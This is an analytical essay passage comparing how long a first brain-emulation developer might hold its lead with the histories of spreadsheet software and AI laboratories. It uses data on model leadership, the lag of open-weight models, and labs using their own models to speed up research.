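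Limited hardware would help rival em suppliers in a way it didn't help rival spreadsheet makers. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why people who gave up 1-2-3 switched to Excel rather than Borland's Quattro, which reviewers also preferred to 1-2-3. Part of their answer is that Microsoft could print extra copies immediately without raising its price. If the best em supplier ran short of computers, its price would rise and some customers would turn to the second best.

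Hanson expects em firms to have higher market shares than today's firms, but lower markups. So his view that rivals would keep up doesn't imply a market with many small suppliers.

### Where ordinary software is a poor guide

Lotus's 70 percent share brought in money, but its programmers still worked at about the same speed as Microsoft's, and Microsoft had several years to prepare a better product while customers waited for Lotus to improve. An em developer could use its ems to develop the next version. If they did ten years of research in the first year, a rival that needed five years to write a better program would finish long after the version it set out to beat had been replaced. The five years that Lotus took to fall, and the five for which pioneers typically led in post-war markets, are therefore no guide to how long the first em developer would lead.

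Ageing code would also be less of a danger to the leader, because a team of fast ems could rewrite in days what would take a human team years. Hanson expects low em wages to push programmers towards code that runs fast rather than code that is easy to change. Software would then age sooner, but this would matter less if replacing it was cheap. The leader could also restart its engineers from saved states to stop their minds growing inflexible, though that wouldn't help if the saved engineers already held a mistaken view. One columnist blamed Lotus's decline on "an infrastructure of 1-2-3 diehards", and an em developer could make a million copies of such employees.

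Fast research wouldn't fix every weakness that has brought down software leaders. Even if Lotus had finished its OS/2 spreadsheet years earlier, the program would still have run on a system that few people bought. An em developer could make the same kind of mistake by designing its software for the wrong hardware, or by refusing to let employers move their ems.

The software comparison becomes more useful again once a second developer has affordable ems and enough hardware to run them. Leaders might then replace one another faster than they did in the spreadsheet market, if trained ems could move from one supplier's software to another's.

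## What AI developers' experience shows

AI laboratories already do a weaker version of what Shulman expected an em developer to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models and use the same models to help build the next ones. Hanson had no example this close for his UberTool test in 2008. The laboratories' record shows how long a leader in such an industry stays ahead, and gives some early evidence on whether using its own product lengthens the lead.

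### Where the comparison fits and where it fails

Apart from the computers that run it, nearly all of an AI model's cost comes before the first sale, as with emulation software. Several firms compete in the software layer, even though this cost structure should make it close to a natural monopoly.

Self-improvement could start much more suddenly with ems than it has with AI, because ems would begin with all their originals' skills. Developers train AI models on data, and a trained model may write good code long before it can choose a good research question, so the self-improvement loop has strengthened gradually in AI.

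AI models are also easier to imitate than ems. A rival can ask a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Someone who rented an em could record her work and train a model on it, but the result would be like the language model trained on a diary. It might take some of the em's customers, but it wouldn't give the rival the cell models, which the em developer would most want to protect. Followers in AI therefore probably find it easier to keep up than followers in emulation would.

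Loyalty also matters less in AI than in brain emulation, because AI models aren't people with friends at rival firms. The engineers who build the models do have such friends, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. An em developer could prevent this by replacing its engineers with emulated copies, if the copies stayed loyal.

AI laboratories compete mostly on what their models can do. But two faithful emulations of the same accountant would be equally good at accounting, so their suppliers would compete mostly on cost.

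### How long leaders have lasted

The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has worked out which model led on each day since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

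Many of those models replaced another from the same firm, so the seven-week median is little evidence of competition between firms. A monopolist that released a better product every seven weeks would have the same median. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the two led for a combined 194 days. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI led for 290 of the 313 days from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to mid-June 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for the other 23.

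But OpenAI's margin was often thin. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch later refitted the index, and its table now has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The margin of error on each score spans more than ten points. The scores Epoch published in May also showed Google leading for two weeks in February and March, but that lead disappeared after the refit.

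The Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, gives a different order. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481, according to Stanford University's yearly report on AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The points work like chess ratings, so a gap of 22 means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. The model from China's DeepSeek, 79 points behind Anthropic's, would still win about 39 percent of comparisons between the two.

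OpenAI has ranked first on Epoch's index most of the time since 2023, but three or four rivals have stayed close enough that who leads depends on which test is used. AI development is therefore not quite a serial monopoly like the spreadsheet market.

### How far behind the followers are

Some developers publish their models' "weights", the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that it had plausibly matched. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

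yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index and got a similar answer: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

The real lags are probably longer than these. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Leading laboratories also don't always release their best models, and an index of published models leaves out the ones they withhold. This is a serious gap in the evidence for this debate, because Shulman expected the leader to keep its best product private while improving it.

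Even seven months is within Hanson's estimate of a year. The lag may be short partly because knowing what works saves a follower many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released. A perfect imitator could skip much of the rest. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite similar estimates for Chinese companies, which suggests that followers do a good deal of research themselves. Followers may be keeping up partly by copying and partly because they are nearly as good at research.

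An 8-point gap translates only loosely into em terms. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 8 points are worth about as much as a 3.4-fold increase in training computing. If running costs differed by the same factor, the leader's ems might cost $10 an hour and the follower's $34. In the invented em-hour market used earlier, with plentiful hardware, the follower would still sell 27 percent of the hours. A lag like the one in AI would therefore give the leader most of the market without driving the follower out.

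A short lead can also be worth a great deal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the latest open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's sales past $65 billion a year. (The sales figure comes from an analyst firm, not published accounts.) Hanson similarly forecast that a short lead in ems could be worth a great deal.

### What laboratories gain from their own models

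Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from pasting in short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents, which work through a task on their own and can write entire files. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes over 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

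Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic also found that human code review became the new bottleneck. It called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If writing code took 60 percent of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only 2.1 times faster.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were logging 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026) described this as more than three days of research output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Mink more cautiously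 called it runtime in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. Runtime can overstate research output because it includes time agents spend on ideas that researchers then discard.

Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic staff survey, in the company's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample and the wording, and noted that its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

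The 9 percent figure given earlier for the strength of the feedback in AI research also comes from the fourfold estimate. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. That works out to a compound gain of about 9 percent per point, compared with a threshold of 15 percent.

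They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true average lower. But a 15-month average could also hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come since Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it would be spread over fewer than nine points, at about 17 percent a point, just above the threshold. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

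The gains might also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process free would only halve the total cost.

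Ems would have less trouble with uneven ability, since an emulated researcher could work on whichever process was holding up the rest.

A laboratory may benefit most from using its own models when the newest one isn't yet on sale. OpenAI's spending on agents for its median researcher rose from about $150 a day in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Mink argues that such early access, together with a large budget for running models, could compound a laboratory's advantage.

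Early access doesn't depend on price, as Yudkowsky's wholesale advantage does, because rivals can't buy an unreleased model. The benefit lasts until the laboratory releases the model or a rival builds one as good. In AI, one of these has usually happened within months, but an em developer might get years of research done in that time.

### Sales, computers and the number of firms

The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and labs' staff have recently grown two- to threefold a year. This looks like the escalation Sutton described. Anyone hoping to join the leaders must spend far more than OpenAI did in 2023.

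Even so, today's number of firms may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors, not customers, fund most of the laboratories' spending. The industry may therefore have more leading firms than its sales could support, and some might leave if investors lost patience. The market could then become much more concentrated, even if the same firms still had the best research.

Sales could also help the leader widen its lead. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computers, and the computers produce better models. They note that this loop can operate within a single firm, but they haven't estimated its strength.

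Their other figures allow a rough estimate. Acceleration sustains itself only if the loops add up to more than 1, and at 9 percent per point the research loop contributes a little under 0.6. Assuming two-thirds of research spending goes on computers and the rest on staff, the sales loop would make up the difference if each index point raised the laboratory's spending on computers by about 4 percent. Laboratories' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the top score has lately risen by about 16 points a year, or about 7 percent more revenue per point.

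That seems more than enough, but some of the revenue growth surely came from customers finding uses for abilities that models already had. Developers also can't always turn money into computers quickly. For example, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A sales loop can speed up every laboratory, so it concentrates the market only if the leader's better product wins it a growing share of customers. Open-weight models a few months behind the leader make that harder. An em developer that kept its ems private, as Shulman advised, would give up the sales loop and rely on the research loop and its backers' money.

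### What a weak loop can say about a strong one

The record so far doesn't test Shulman's central claim, because no laboratory has had a strong loop to itself. The leading laboratories began using coding agents at about the same time, and developers of open-weight models can rent agents or run their own. When everyone's research speeds up together, both Hanson and Shulman would expect rivals to stay roughly as close as before.

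The lag of open-weight models grew slightly as self-use spread, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Shulman's argument predicts a growing lag, but a one-month difference could easily have other causes, such as unequal access to chips.

As in the leakage model, the gap in capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. At 16 points a year, a follower six months behind is 8 points behind. If the leader alone began to improve ten times as fast, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 80 points, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that large gaps could open up between the capabilities of firms' models even if the firms differ fairly little in technical skill.

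The AI record is more informative about leakage. It shows that in a field with many well-funded rivals, published research and products anyone can query, followers can catch up in months rather than the years imitation took in Mansfield's study. An em industry might have similar rivals and published research, but nobody could obtain cell models or measurements of living brains by questioning an em.

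Better evidence could come from AI before anyone builds an em. In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective computing, which combines better algorithms with more computers, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster said 8 percent. If this happened at one laboratory first, the gap in index points between that laboratory and the next would test Shulman's argument much more closely than anything available now.

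The laboratories might decide not to run that test. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If the leaders alone slowed down, their rivals would gain on them. A rule that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve the gaps that existed when it began.
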